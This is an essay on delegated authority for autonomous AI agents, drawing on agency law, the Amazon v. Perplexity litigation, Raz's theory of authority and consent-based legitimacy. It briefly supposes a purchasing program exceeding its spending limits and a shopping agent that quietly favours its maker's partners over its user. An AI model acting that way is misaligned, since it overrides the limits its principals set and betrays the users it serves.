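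Outsiders who deal with an agent usually can't see the agent's instructions. Section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency therefore recognises "apparent authority", which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. Under section 3.11, apparent authority ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority, so an agent may still be able to commit the principal to a contract after its actual authority has ended.

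A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. Under section 4.01, ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The principal generally has to know the material facts, must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, and can't ratify once the other party has withdrawn.

### Two hundred chairs

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent, for now a human employee, on Monday to buy 200 office chairs at up to $50 each. On Tuesday the finance director freezes the furniture budget. On Wednesday the agent orders 200 chairs at $48 each.

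If nobody told the agent about the freeze, and the agent had no other sign of it, the agent had actual authority on Wednesday. The company must pay, and it has no complaint against the agent, because it should have told the agent on Tuesday.

If a manager calls on Tuesday to cancel the purchase, the agent's authority ends with that call. An agent who orders anyway breaches the duty in section 8.09 to act only within actual authority. But suppose the company wrote to the seller on Monday to introduce the agent as its buyer, and never wrote again to say that had changed. When the agent orders on Wednesday, the seller still reasonably believes the agent has authority because of the company's letter. The company must pay the seller, and can try to recover its loss from the agent.

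Other combinations of what the two sides knew give different results. These all assume that the company hasn't ratified the purchase.

| What the agent knew on Wednesday | What the seller had to go on | Actual authority? | Must the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the freeze | The Monday letter | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing about the freeze | The company had told the seller about the freeze | Yes | Doubtful |
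| A manager had called off the purchase | The Monday letter | No | Yes |
| A manager had called off the purchase | The company had told the seller too | No | No |
| A manager had called off the purchase | Only the agent's own word | No | No |
| A notice to all staff had stopped furniture purchases | The Monday letter | No | Yes |
| Nothing about the freeze, but the agent paid $55 a chair | The Monday letter, with no mention of a price limit | No | Yes |
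| Nothing about the freeze, but the agent paid $55 a chair | The Monday letter, which stated the $50 limit | No | No |

The case is doubtful when the company has told the seller directly that it isn't buying furniture but the agent has had no notice. On the wording of section 3.10, the agent's authority survives, yet it would be surprising if the seller could take the order anyway and demand payment. The seller who has only the agent's word would have a stronger claim if the company had noticed the misunderstanding and let it stand, because under section 2.05 a company that knowingly leaves someone with a false belief of this kind can be liable when that person relies on it.

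Now suppose the manager had called off the purchase and the seller knew it, so the company owes nothing. When the chairs arrive on Thursday, the manager learns what happened, likes the chairs and decides to keep them. This decision is called ratification, and it means the company must pay for all 200. The law now treats the agent's order as authorised, even though the agent had no permission on Wednesday and took a chance. Ratification works tolerably well for chairs because the company could have sent them back. It would do little for a tenant whose benefit stopped and who lost the flat before the council approved the suspension.

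Two results here bear on autonomous systems. First, the company has to pay in several cases where the agent had no right to buy, so an action can bind the principal without being authorised. Second, in the simplest case, Monday's instruction still confers authority on Wednesday, although it is out of date. That is more lenient than McPhillips's proposal, under which a command to a warehouse robot stops being valid once the facts behind it change, whether or not the robot could have known. The leniency makes sense for people, since it would be harsh to blame an employee for not knowing about a meeting that nobody mentioned, but it is harder to justify for a program that could have looked up the budget before each order.

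### Replacing the employee with a program

If the purchasing agent is a program, the definition of agency no longer fits, because it requires two persons and the agent's consent. A program is not a legal person and can't consent. An official comment on section 1.04 treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The chair order can still be a valid contract, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, allows programs to form contracts even if no human reviewed what they did. Whether the rules about authority should apply to the program by analogy is still an open question.

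The difficulty is greatest with "reasonably believes". Suppose the finance director enters Tuesday's freeze in the accounting system. The purchasing program has access to that system, but nobody set it up to check there before ordering. If we go by the data the program had received, it had no notice of the freeze and kept its authority. If we go by what a sensible human buyer with the same access would have known, the program may have lost its authority, because many buyers would check the budget before spending $9,600. If we go by what the company knew, it knew about the freeze all along, and the program missed it only because of how the company had set things up.

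The rule that withdrawing authority requires notice protects human agents, who might otherwise be held responsible for ignoring a decision they never heard about. A program has no wages or reputation to protect, so it seems better to judge it by the information it could readily have obtained. The deployer would then be responsible for connecting the program to the accounting system.

Some legal scholars want to go further and treat software agents as human agents, because agency law already addresses the situations they create. It sets out when a seller can rely on an order, and it places the loss from a misleading appearance of authority on whoever created that appearance. It also sets a better standard than literal obedience. A program told to "buy 200 chairs at up to $50" that orders 200 dolls' house chairs at $3 has followed the words, but no reasonable agent would have understood them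 that way.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, which they regard as fundamentally software. The law controls human agents partly through incentives and penalties, which they think is the wrong way to control a program. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to find the means. They think much of the control can come from application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program can make of another. In the chairs case, the company's payment service could refuse any order after the freeze, even if the program still treated the order as authorized, which is arguably a stronger control than suing an employee afterwards.

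An interface can only enforce a limit that somebody has entered, though. If nobody enters the freeze, the interface won't block the payment, just as the council's housing agent couldn't apply a March policy it never received. Some limits are also hard to turn into a list of forbidden requests. A payment service can enforce the $50 limit, but it can't easily tell whether the chairs are the kind the company meant.

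Desai and Riedl find that agency law includes duties that computer science lacks. A human agent must be loyal to the principal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they argue that developers should train AI agents to follow these duties too. A shopping program that quietly favours its maker's business partners might stay within every spending limit and still fall short of these duties to its user.

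Another objection is that treating the program as an agent gives its deployer someone to blame. Air Canada's website chatbot offered a passenger a fare that the airline didn't want to honour. The Canadian tribunal that heard the case understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable. A company whose program paid $55 a chair could try a similar argument by pointing to a limit that only the company knew about.

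The alternative is to look only at what the deployer did. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take roughly this approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack intentions, and that the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. The company connected its purchasing program to a payment account and left it running after the freeze, so the company should pay for the chairs.

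In most sales, the deployer view gives the same result as apparent authority, because a company that lets a program order through its account has shown the seller by its conduct that those orders are its own. The deployer view seems right about who should pay, and it avoids the puzzle of what a program believes. But it is less helpful for judging the program's action, because a company can take every reasonable care and its program can still buy the wrong chairs. It is still worth asking whether the purchase fell within a sensible reading of the instructions when the program made it, even if only people and companies answer for the result. The deployer view also depends on knowing who the deployer is, which is a problem when one company builds the agent and somebody else deploys it.

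### Amazon v. Perplexity

Since November 2025, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over whether a shopper can send an AI agent into Amazon's store. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a shopper asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for its next step. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

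The shopper asked for the purchase, so the dispute is mainly over permission from Amazon. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. The Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation.

On 9 March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they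 had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later.

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a service that accessed people's Facebook accounts with passwords they had shared. The court held that Facebook could still bar the company, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised access. On this approach, an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

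On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on the word "whoever". The Act punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took the word to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

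The judges thought that Perplexity itself had not accessed them, because the shopper's own browser requested every page and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray explain that this distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, in which the court had focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had gained access. The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by using an AI browser.

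The court found that only the shopper had entered the store, so it did not decide whether a shopper could authorise Perplexity to enter over Amazon's objection. McCarthy quotes the judges' explicit disclaimer, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court was assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far.

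The result depends heavily on where the software runs. Ropes & Gray think it might have been different if Perplexity's servers had requested the pages directly. Yet the shopper's instruction, the purchase and Amazon's objection would all have been the same. Which machine sent the request is therefore a poor guide to whether Perplexity was entitled to act in Amazon's store, though it may be a sensible test under a statute about breaking into computers.

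Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. It also quotes the concern in the August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. This argument is about what the shopper promised Amazon, so calling the agent a tool doesn't answer it.

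At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Bonnie Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Because employees are persons, such a claim would avoid the obstacle Amazon met in August. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it must still prove (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

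It isn't clear that Amazon should win the underlying argument. Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements, and a shopper might fairly ask why a shop should choose who helps them read its website. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems either way. If websites can bar people by contract, someone who hasn't read the terms could incur serious liability through ordinary internet use. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and site owners need some power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks.

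Amazon's complaint about concealment seems stronger than its claim to decide who may help a shopper. Constantin reports that Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Someone who doubts that Amazon should have the final say over shopping agents can still think an agent should identify itself. An agent that doesn't identify itself gets access without giving Amazon a chance to object, because Amazon can't tell that it is an agent.

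### People outside the delegation

Valid delegation settles many questions between principal and agent. If the agent acted within its authority, the principal can't disown the purchase or blame the agent for making it. If the agent exceeded its authority, the principal has a complaint against the agent, even when the principal must still pay the seller. These questions can be answered from what the two of them said, what the agent could know, and when.

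Delegated authority doesn't establish that the principal was entitled to have the thing done. Suppose a landlord tells a locksmith to change the locks on a flat while the tenant is at work. The instruction is clear and recent, and the landlord hasn't withdrawn it. If the landlord had no right to evict the tenant, the instruction doesn't justify locking the tenant out. The same is true if a program deactivates the tenant's electronic key instead.

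Agency law separates liability for an act from authorisation of it. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer can be liable when an employee injures someone by driving carelessly on the job, even though the employer didn't authorise the careless driving. Under section 3.04, a principal can act through an agent only if the principal would have the capacity to act in person at the time the agent acts. A principal can't gain a power over other people by appointing a person or a system to exercise it.

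Apparent authority mainly protects outsiders who choose to deal with the agent. The furniture seller could read the company's letter, ring up to check, or decline the order, but the tenant in the housing case had no such choice. The council's right to stop the payment doesn't depend on whether the tenant reasonably believed its agent had authority. That right over the household has to come from something else, perhaps consent or public authorisation.

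Under the ordinary rules of agency, a human officer who suspended the payment on 3 June without knowing of the March policy would still have had actual authority as between the officer and the council, because nobody had given notice of the change. The council could hardly discipline them. But the tenant's complaint is against the council, whose March policy required an officer's consent. If the officer had suspended the payment automatically, on the January instruction and without considering whether to consent, the household would have lost the protection the council had adopted for it. The council can't excuse that by showing that it forgot to tell its staff about the new policy or to update its software.

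## Better results as a ground of authority

The council might argue that it has the right to use the agent on this household because the agent decides housing cases better than its officers do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of this kind of authority. His "service conception" holds that a legitimate authority serves the people subject to it by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

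In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nobody could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Wolff thought that rational people must always act on their own moral judgement, and that they fail in this duty if they do something because they were told to. Raz replied that people who insist on their own judgement sometimes act worse as a result.

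### Raz's conditions

Raz's central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, quotes an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron recognises New Jersey's authority on traffic speed if he reckons that he will drive more safely and efficiently by obeying its limits than by working out the best speed for each stretch of road.

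Suppose two people take a quarrel to an arbitrator. Under Raz's dependence thesis, the arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to them, such as what they promised each other. Under his pre-emption thesis, the ruling then replaces those reasons. If the parties weighed the ruling against the arguments the arbitrator had already considered, they would be deciding the quarrel again. But a directive replaces only the reasons within its scope. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction can override an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the work is dangerous.

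Raz also accepted that people should decide some matters for themselves even if they decide badly. This is his independence condition. Government psychologists might be able to direct a man to better friends than he would find alone, but it would still be better for him to choose his own.

Finally, people must be able to find out that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes Raz's statement that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects".

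Under these conditions, authority varies by person and by subject. A rule may bind one officer but not a colleague who knows the subject better, and the next rule may bind that colleague. Raz therefore doubted that states have all the authority they claim, which extends to everyone and to any subject they choose to address.

### How a system can lose its lead without changing

The following figures are invented. An agent and a housing officer decide the same kinds of case. The agent is right in 92% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and the officer in 80% and 75%. If $u$ is the share of cases that are unusual, their overall percentages of right decisions are:

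$$\text{agent} = 92(1-u) + 60u = 92 - 32u$$

$$\text{officer} = 80(1-u) + 75u = 80 - 5u$$

| Share of unusual cases | Agent decides all | Officer decides all | Agent decides ordinary cases, officer unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| 44.4% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

When 10% of cases are unusual, the agent gets clearly better results than the officer. Then a flood displaces hundreds of families, and half the cases involve an address that doesn't match the records. The agent now does slightly worse than the officer, although its code hasn't changed. If the council justified using the agent by its better results, it no longer has that justification.

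Even before the flood, the officer did better than the agent in unusual cases, so on Raz's view the agent had no claim to the officer's deference in those cases, despite its overall lead. An average of 88.8% supports following the agent in everything only if nobody can tell which cases are unusual. If somebody can, leaving those cases to the officer and the rest to the agent gives better results than either achieves alone.

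Dividing the work between the agent and the officer depends on sorting the cases well. Suppose a sorting program catches every unusual case but also sends some ordinary ones to the officer. If 10% of cases are unusual and the program misdirects more than about 14% of the ordinary ones, the council would get better results by leaving everything to the agent. A program that flags anything slightly odd could easily exceed that threshold.

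Probably no one would notice that the agent had lost its lead. The tenant sees one decision and the officer sees many, but neither learns how often the agent is right unless someone investigates the cases afterwards. The council could commission an audit, but by the usual statistical standards it would need about 150 unusual cases from each decision-maker to tell a 60% success rate from a 75% one. If one case in ten is unusual, finding that many means looking through about 1,500 decisions by each. The mix of cases might change again before the audit was finished. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper, but it would miss the people who never appeal.

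The comparison also depends on the officer's skill. Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's account to automated government decisions and lists complacency and loss of skill among the dangers of automation. Suppose that after a year of relying on the agent, the officer is right in only 70% of ordinary cases and 65% of unusual ones. With half the cases unusual, the officer's overall accuracy falls to 67.5%, again below the agent's 76%. A system should not gain authority by making people worse at their jobs, so the fair comparison is with an officer who has stayed in practice.

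All these percentages depend on knowing what a right decision is. If the developers trained the agent on past decisions and count it as right when it matches them, 92% measures how well it imitates the officers who made them. Cyr asks what a system is trained to optimise, and points to wrongly coded rules, biased data and correlations with no causal link. Even a useful correlation might not satisfy the dependence thesis, which on Kirby's reading requires commands to come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. A model may predict ineligibility quite well from a household's postcode, but the postcode isn't a reason to stop anyone's rent.

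### Competence and entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt challenge the idea that better results give someone authority. In their example, you would manage a friend's money better than your friend does, but you have no right to manage it. They think the same holds in small matters, so being good at picking the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle you to choose for others. Even good management leaves a "residual moral complaint", in their words, because your friend can see the healthy balance and still ask who put you in charge.

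The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a similar objection against Raz, described in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011). Darwall imagines that he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him. Yet if he ignores her, he has only been imprudent. He hasn't disobeyed anyone, and she has no standing to demand that he comply.

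A defender of Raz can appeal first to the independence condition. How people run their finances is largely their own business, so it matters more that your friend makes the decision than that the decision is good. This reply handles the original example, but it has trouble if your friend finds pensions tedious and has never cared which fund the money is in. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, discusses a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina, and notes that a member indifferent to such toys easily meets the independence condition, because little is lost when the board decides. By the same reasoning, little is lost when you choose the pension fund, yet moving the money without asking would still be wrong.

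The defender could answer that control over one's own money is valuable even to someone who is bored by it. That may well be true, but then whether you have authority depends almost entirely on the independence condition and hardly at all on your investment record.

Raz gave a different reply to Darwall. He agreed that the expert has only epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe, and not practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. Once she has told Darwall which fund is best and he believes her, he knows as much as she does about that choice, so she no longer meets the normal justification thesis. Raz thought that practical authority needs something more than expert opinion, such as an instruction that solves a coordination problem. For example, there may be no right side of the road to drive on until someone makes a rule and other drivers follow it.

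This reply seems right about many automated systems, and it weakens their claim to authority. An agent that reports a household as ineligible resembles the financial expert. If it is reliable, the officer should believe it but has no duty to obey it. A program that sends ambulances to emergencies has a better claim to authority in Raz's sense. If one crew ignores it and drives to a closer patient, the patient assigned to that crew may be left without an ambulance, because the other crews are relying on the program's plan.

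Raz also separated the power to impose duties from the right to rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that the normal justification thesis shows only that someone has a duty to act as directed. It need not show that the authority has a right to their obedience. This protects his theory from Darwall's objection, but it gives the council very little support. The council's agent stopped a payment and didn't direct the tenant to do anything. Without a further premise, a theory about when people should follow an authority's directives can't establish when the authority may act on them.

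The council might point out that the tenant presumably has a reason to take only the public money they are entitled to, just as taxpayers have a reason to contribute their share. People are somewhat biased when they judge their own entitlements, so the tenant might act better on that reason by accepting the agent's findings. This could support a duty to repay money the tenant shouldn't have had. But it doesn't follow that the council may enforce that duty by cutting off the rent, just as a friend's duty to repay a loan wouldn't entitle you to empty their account.

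The problem is worse when the would-be authority is wicked. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adapts a case in which the Nazis ask their opponent George to run a chemical weapons factory. George is so bad at the job that he will slow production by taking it and following orders. He therefore acts better on his own reasons by obeying the Nazis, so the normal justification thesis appears to give them authority over him. Nathan Adams has proposed that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. The council could meet that requirement but its software probably could not, which is another reason to ask about the council's authority and not the agent's.

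*The Limits of Razian Authority* reviews the complaint that Raz's account justifies too much. It finds that Raz did limit the subjects an authority can rule on, but that he is more vulnerable to Scott Hershovitz's objection about procedure. Hershovitz argues that Raz's normal justification thesis fails to deny legitimacy to rational and expert dictators. An accurate autonomous system that nobody can question looks uncomfortably similar to such a dictator.

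### Whether anyone can know that an opaque system is reliable

On Raz's account, opacity alone doesn't defeat a claim to authority. People rely on thermometers without understanding them, and Cyr notes that the pre-emption thesis counts against checking the reasons behind an authority's directive. A long record of correct decisions could show that a model is reliable even if nobody can explain how it reaches them.

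But a record covers a class of cases, and when a system is opaque, it is hard to tell whether a new case belongs to that class. Suppose the council knows that the agent is right in 92% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. If the agent gives no sign of which kind it is dealing with, the officer can't tell whether to defer. The test results may also be in a file that the tenant has never seen. Raz's condition is that the subjects of an authority can know that it is legitimate, so results that only the operator can see wouldn't meet that condition for the tenant.

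Raz held that people must be able to learn whether an authority is legitimate through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. A few good trips might be enough to justify trusting a route planner. For a system that can stop someone's rent support, a sensible inquiry would need accuracy figures for households like theirs, probably produced by someone other than the vendor.

Kirby asks whether subjects must believe that the authority is legitimate, or whether it is enough that they could find out. He finds support for both readings in Raz's work and argues that neither gives Raz everything he wants. If belief is required, following an authority is still an exercise of one's own judgement, but a tenant who distrusts all computers is never under the agent's authority, however good it is. If belief isn't required, the agent can have authority over that tenant, but Raz can no longer explain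 how accepting authority is consistent with relying on oneself.

Placani doubts that people can often have the knowledge Raz requires. An officer may treat the agent as an authority because following it usually goes well, without having grounds to believe that its authority is real. It may also be unclear what counts as acting better on one's reasons, or how to compare better decisions with the value of making one's own. The last problem is serious for the council, because an audit could establish that the agent is right nine percentage points more often than an officer, but not how many points would make up for a tenant's loss of control.

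### A reliable system and a doubtful action

An authority can make a mistake without losing its standing, because Raz requires it to be reliable in the long run. If a single error ended an arbitrator's authority, the loser of every case would claim to have found one. So if the agent wrongly suspends a payment in an ordinary case, and nobody had any sign of the error, Raz's account can still justify the officer's decision to defer to the agent.

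An agent's average performance is less useful when someone knows that a particular action is doubtful. Suppose the officer sees that two records conflict because a clerk has entered a child's birthday as 2081. The agent's 88.8% average is then little guide to whether it handled this case correctly, because most of the cases behind that figure didn't contain the mistake.

Some critics of Raz generalise this point. They argue that an authority's decision can't make it rational to ignore the facts of a case, and that deciding when to make an exception brings back all the deliberation that authority was supposed to save. Raz's main answer was to make exceptions only in clear cases and not to look for less clear ones. That rule is workable for an officer with a large caseload, who needn't reopen every file but should stop when a problem is obvious.

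An agent acting alone has nobody in that position. Developers can program it to hold off when its confidence is low, but its confidence may be high in the unusual cases it gets wrong. It also isn't enough for the agent to flag a doubt and then proceed. Once there is a specific reason to think an action may be wrong, the people who run the system need a justification for that action, and the system's success in other cases doesn't provide one.

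### Advice, coercion and actions that can't be undone

Better results justify deference most strongly when people choose to take advice. Raz discussed a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in 20% more cases than he does. In the passage Rondel quotes, Raz claimed that letting the expert's advice tilt the balance will sometimes improve his own decisions. He still makes the decision, and he can stop listening if the advice gets worse. A housing officer who consults an accurate agent is in much the same position.

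Rondel mentions the widely held view that political power requires a justification every reasonable person could accept, because it involves coercion. Reasonable people disagree about which outcomes are best and who the experts are, so good results by one group's standard may not be enough to justify coercion. This requirement is demanding, and someone who wants the government to prevent murder may not care whether every reasonable person accepts the government's theory of expertise.

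Functionalists about political authority build on that thought. They hold that some ends, such as basic security or a minimally just legal order, are so urgent that a state may use force to secure them whether or not its subjects consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects with the case of a state that annexes part of its neighbour's territory and then governs the people there justly. Most of us still think it had no right to rule them. Functionalists answer that real annexations bring injustice and violence, and that this influences our reaction. But we seem to react the same way when there is no violence. If a software company found a way into the council's payment system and began deciding housing cases more accurately than the council, the tenants would get better decisions, but the company would have no right to make them.

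Cyr adds that for some decisions, who makes them matters more than whether they are right. A community may want to make a decision itself, or want it made by a responsible moral agent who has taken seriously what the decision means. He thinks no decision is of this kind by nature, and that people choose which ones to treat this way. So the council can't settle whether stopping a family's rent is such a decision by measuring how accurately its agent makes it.

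Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, which is a particular weakness when an action can't be undone. Suppose the invented percentages hold for suspensions specifically. In an ordinary case, the agent is right 92 times for every 8 times it is wrong, so suspending makes sense if a wrongful suspension is less than 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. In an unusual case, the threshold is only 1.5 times. The council can usually try to recover a month's overpayment, but a family that has lost its flat may not get it back. Even the officer, who is right in 75% of unusual cases, should hold off if a wrongful suspension is more than three times as bad.

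Good results can still sometimes justify acting on a person without their agreement. If a bank's program blocks a transfer of a customer's savings to a fraudster while the customer is on a plane, the bank has probably done the right thing, much like a stranger who pulls someone out of the way of a bus. But once the plane lands and the bank can ask the customer, it can't justify keeping control of the account by saying that its program manages money better.

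## Consent and public authorisation

The council claims a right to decide housing cases. A software company that broke into the council's payment system would have no such right, however accurate its decisions. If accuracy can't explain the difference, the tenant's agreement might, or a justification the tenant couldn't reasonably reject, or the votes of the town's residents. Philosophers developed all three ideas to justify the state's power, and Stone and Mittelstadt test them on automated decisions. They don't expect any one idea to justify every system. Consent might justify some and a democratic decision others, depending on the kind of power the system exercises and how hard it is to get that power authorised.

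### Consent

The argument from consent begins with the idea that people should direct their own lives. A state interferes with this when it forces someone to obey a law they disagree with. But if they have agreed to give the state some control, because they expect to be better off, its power over them comes partly from their own choice. Similarly, a dentist may drill your tooth because you have agreed to it.

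Consent makes a system's actions legitimate only if it is informed and voluntary. To give informed consent, people must at least know that the system is in use. In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting* reports that only 17% disclosed their use of automated decision-making in the information they must publish about their work, and 43% didn't mention automation there at all. Some of those agencies may not have been using their authority, but the public had no easy way to tell.

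Stone and Mittelstadt also think it is a problem that people don't understand how these systems work. A model can combine millions of interdependent features, and it isn't clear how much existing tools for explaining models help non-experts. This objection seems weaker. Patients consent to anaesthetics without knowing any pharmacology, because they only need to know what will happen to them, how often it goes wrong and what else they could choose.

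People often have no alternative to an automated system. A defendant can't take their case to a court that doesn't use risk scores. Every lender in a market may use similar software, or the only school without an automated admissions process may be too far away. A tenant who agrees to automated processing because the rent depends on it gives the council little justification for using it. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so consent most often fails to justify a system's use on the people with most to lose. They conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes systems.

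Even good consent may not last once the system is running. A customer who lets a budgeting app move spare money into savings has agreed to an update that makes the transfers faster, but not to one that puts the money into shares, because that difference would have mattered to them when they gave permission. Companies often try to avoid the issue with a clause that lets them change the service whenever they like. Such a clause may cover small repairs, but it can't inform customers about a use the company hadn't thought of when they signed. Asking again after every update would be no better, since people stop reading a request they see every week. A sensible company would ask only about the changes that matter and leave the new function off until the customer answers.

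People can also change their minds while an action is under way. Suppose a passenger on a freeway tells a driverless car to stop and let them out. They have withdrawn their consent to the journey, but stopping in the lane would endanger them and everyone behind. The company no longer has permission to continue to the destination, but it still has a duty to end the ride safely, probably at the next exit. It shouldn't treat the difficulty of stopping as permission to finish the journey. If an action can't be interrupted, the person needs to know that before it starts, because they won't get another chance to refuse.

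The biggest difficulty with consent is that some of the people affected were never asked. Robotaxi passengers accept the company's terms, but the woman whom a Cruise car dragged along a San Francisco street had accepted nothing, and neither had the crews working in the freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered. A user can't consent for them, just as a shopper's permission doesn't settle whether Amazon must admit Perplexity's agent. Walking on a public street doesn't amount to accepting the traffic there, because staying indoors isn't a reasonable alternative. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work either, because any pedestrian could then veto every car on the road, including those with human drivers.

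Bystanders have not agreed to anything, so the argument that they would have agreed if asked on fair terms depends on whether those terms are reasonable. It may be true of many road rules that bystanders would have agreed to them.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls based legitimacy on reasonableness. He assumed that reasonable people propose only rules they would accept themselves. They also recognise that moral and political questions are hard, and that thoughtful people with different experiences will answer them differently. On his view, the state exercises power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The arguments for those essentials must be public reasons, which draw on common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. A religious doctrine isn't a public reason, because reasonable people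 can reject it.

Reuben Binns, whose work Stone and Mittelstadt discuss, has proposed public reason as common ground when those who make an automated decision and those subject to it disagree. A rule can meet this standard without anyone's individual consent, which makes the standard attractive for bystanders.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls meant public reason only for questions about basic rights and the main institutions of society, and thought that "many if not most political questions" lay outside that set. Public reasons are useful only if they are complete, meaning that they can settle most of the questions people use them to answer. Stone and Mittelstadt think they often can't settle the detailed choices involved in running an automated system.

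Their example is a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose a court uses it on 1,000 defendants and detains anyone whose risk score is above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Detained, but would not have reoffended | Released, and reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 120 |
| Low | 160 | 40 |

Moving to the low cut-off means 120 more needless detentions and 80 fewer reoffenders released. This is an improvement only if releasing a reoffender is more than 1.5 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. How the two mistakes compare depends partly on what detention does to people's jobs, health and families, and on what crime does to a neighbourhood. People can reasonably think that the mistakes are equally bad or that releasing a reoffender is twice as bad. Public reason rules out some policies, such as a lower cut-off for one religion, but it doesn't settle which of these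 two cut-offs to use.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow for exceptions. Members of a profession may share enough beliefs to settle questions that divide the general public. And Iason Gabriel has argued that some technologies, together with the people and rules around them, now belong to the basic structure of society because they shape its major institutions. If so, questions about them are the kind that Rawls thought public reason could answer.

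Gabriel's argument is persuasive for a national benefits system, on which millions of people depend for their basic security. But a system can belong to the basic structure while most of the choices within it are still matters of detail. Public reason might establish that a benefits system must treat citizens as equals and protect them from destitution, though somebody would still have to choose the cut-off for eligibility.

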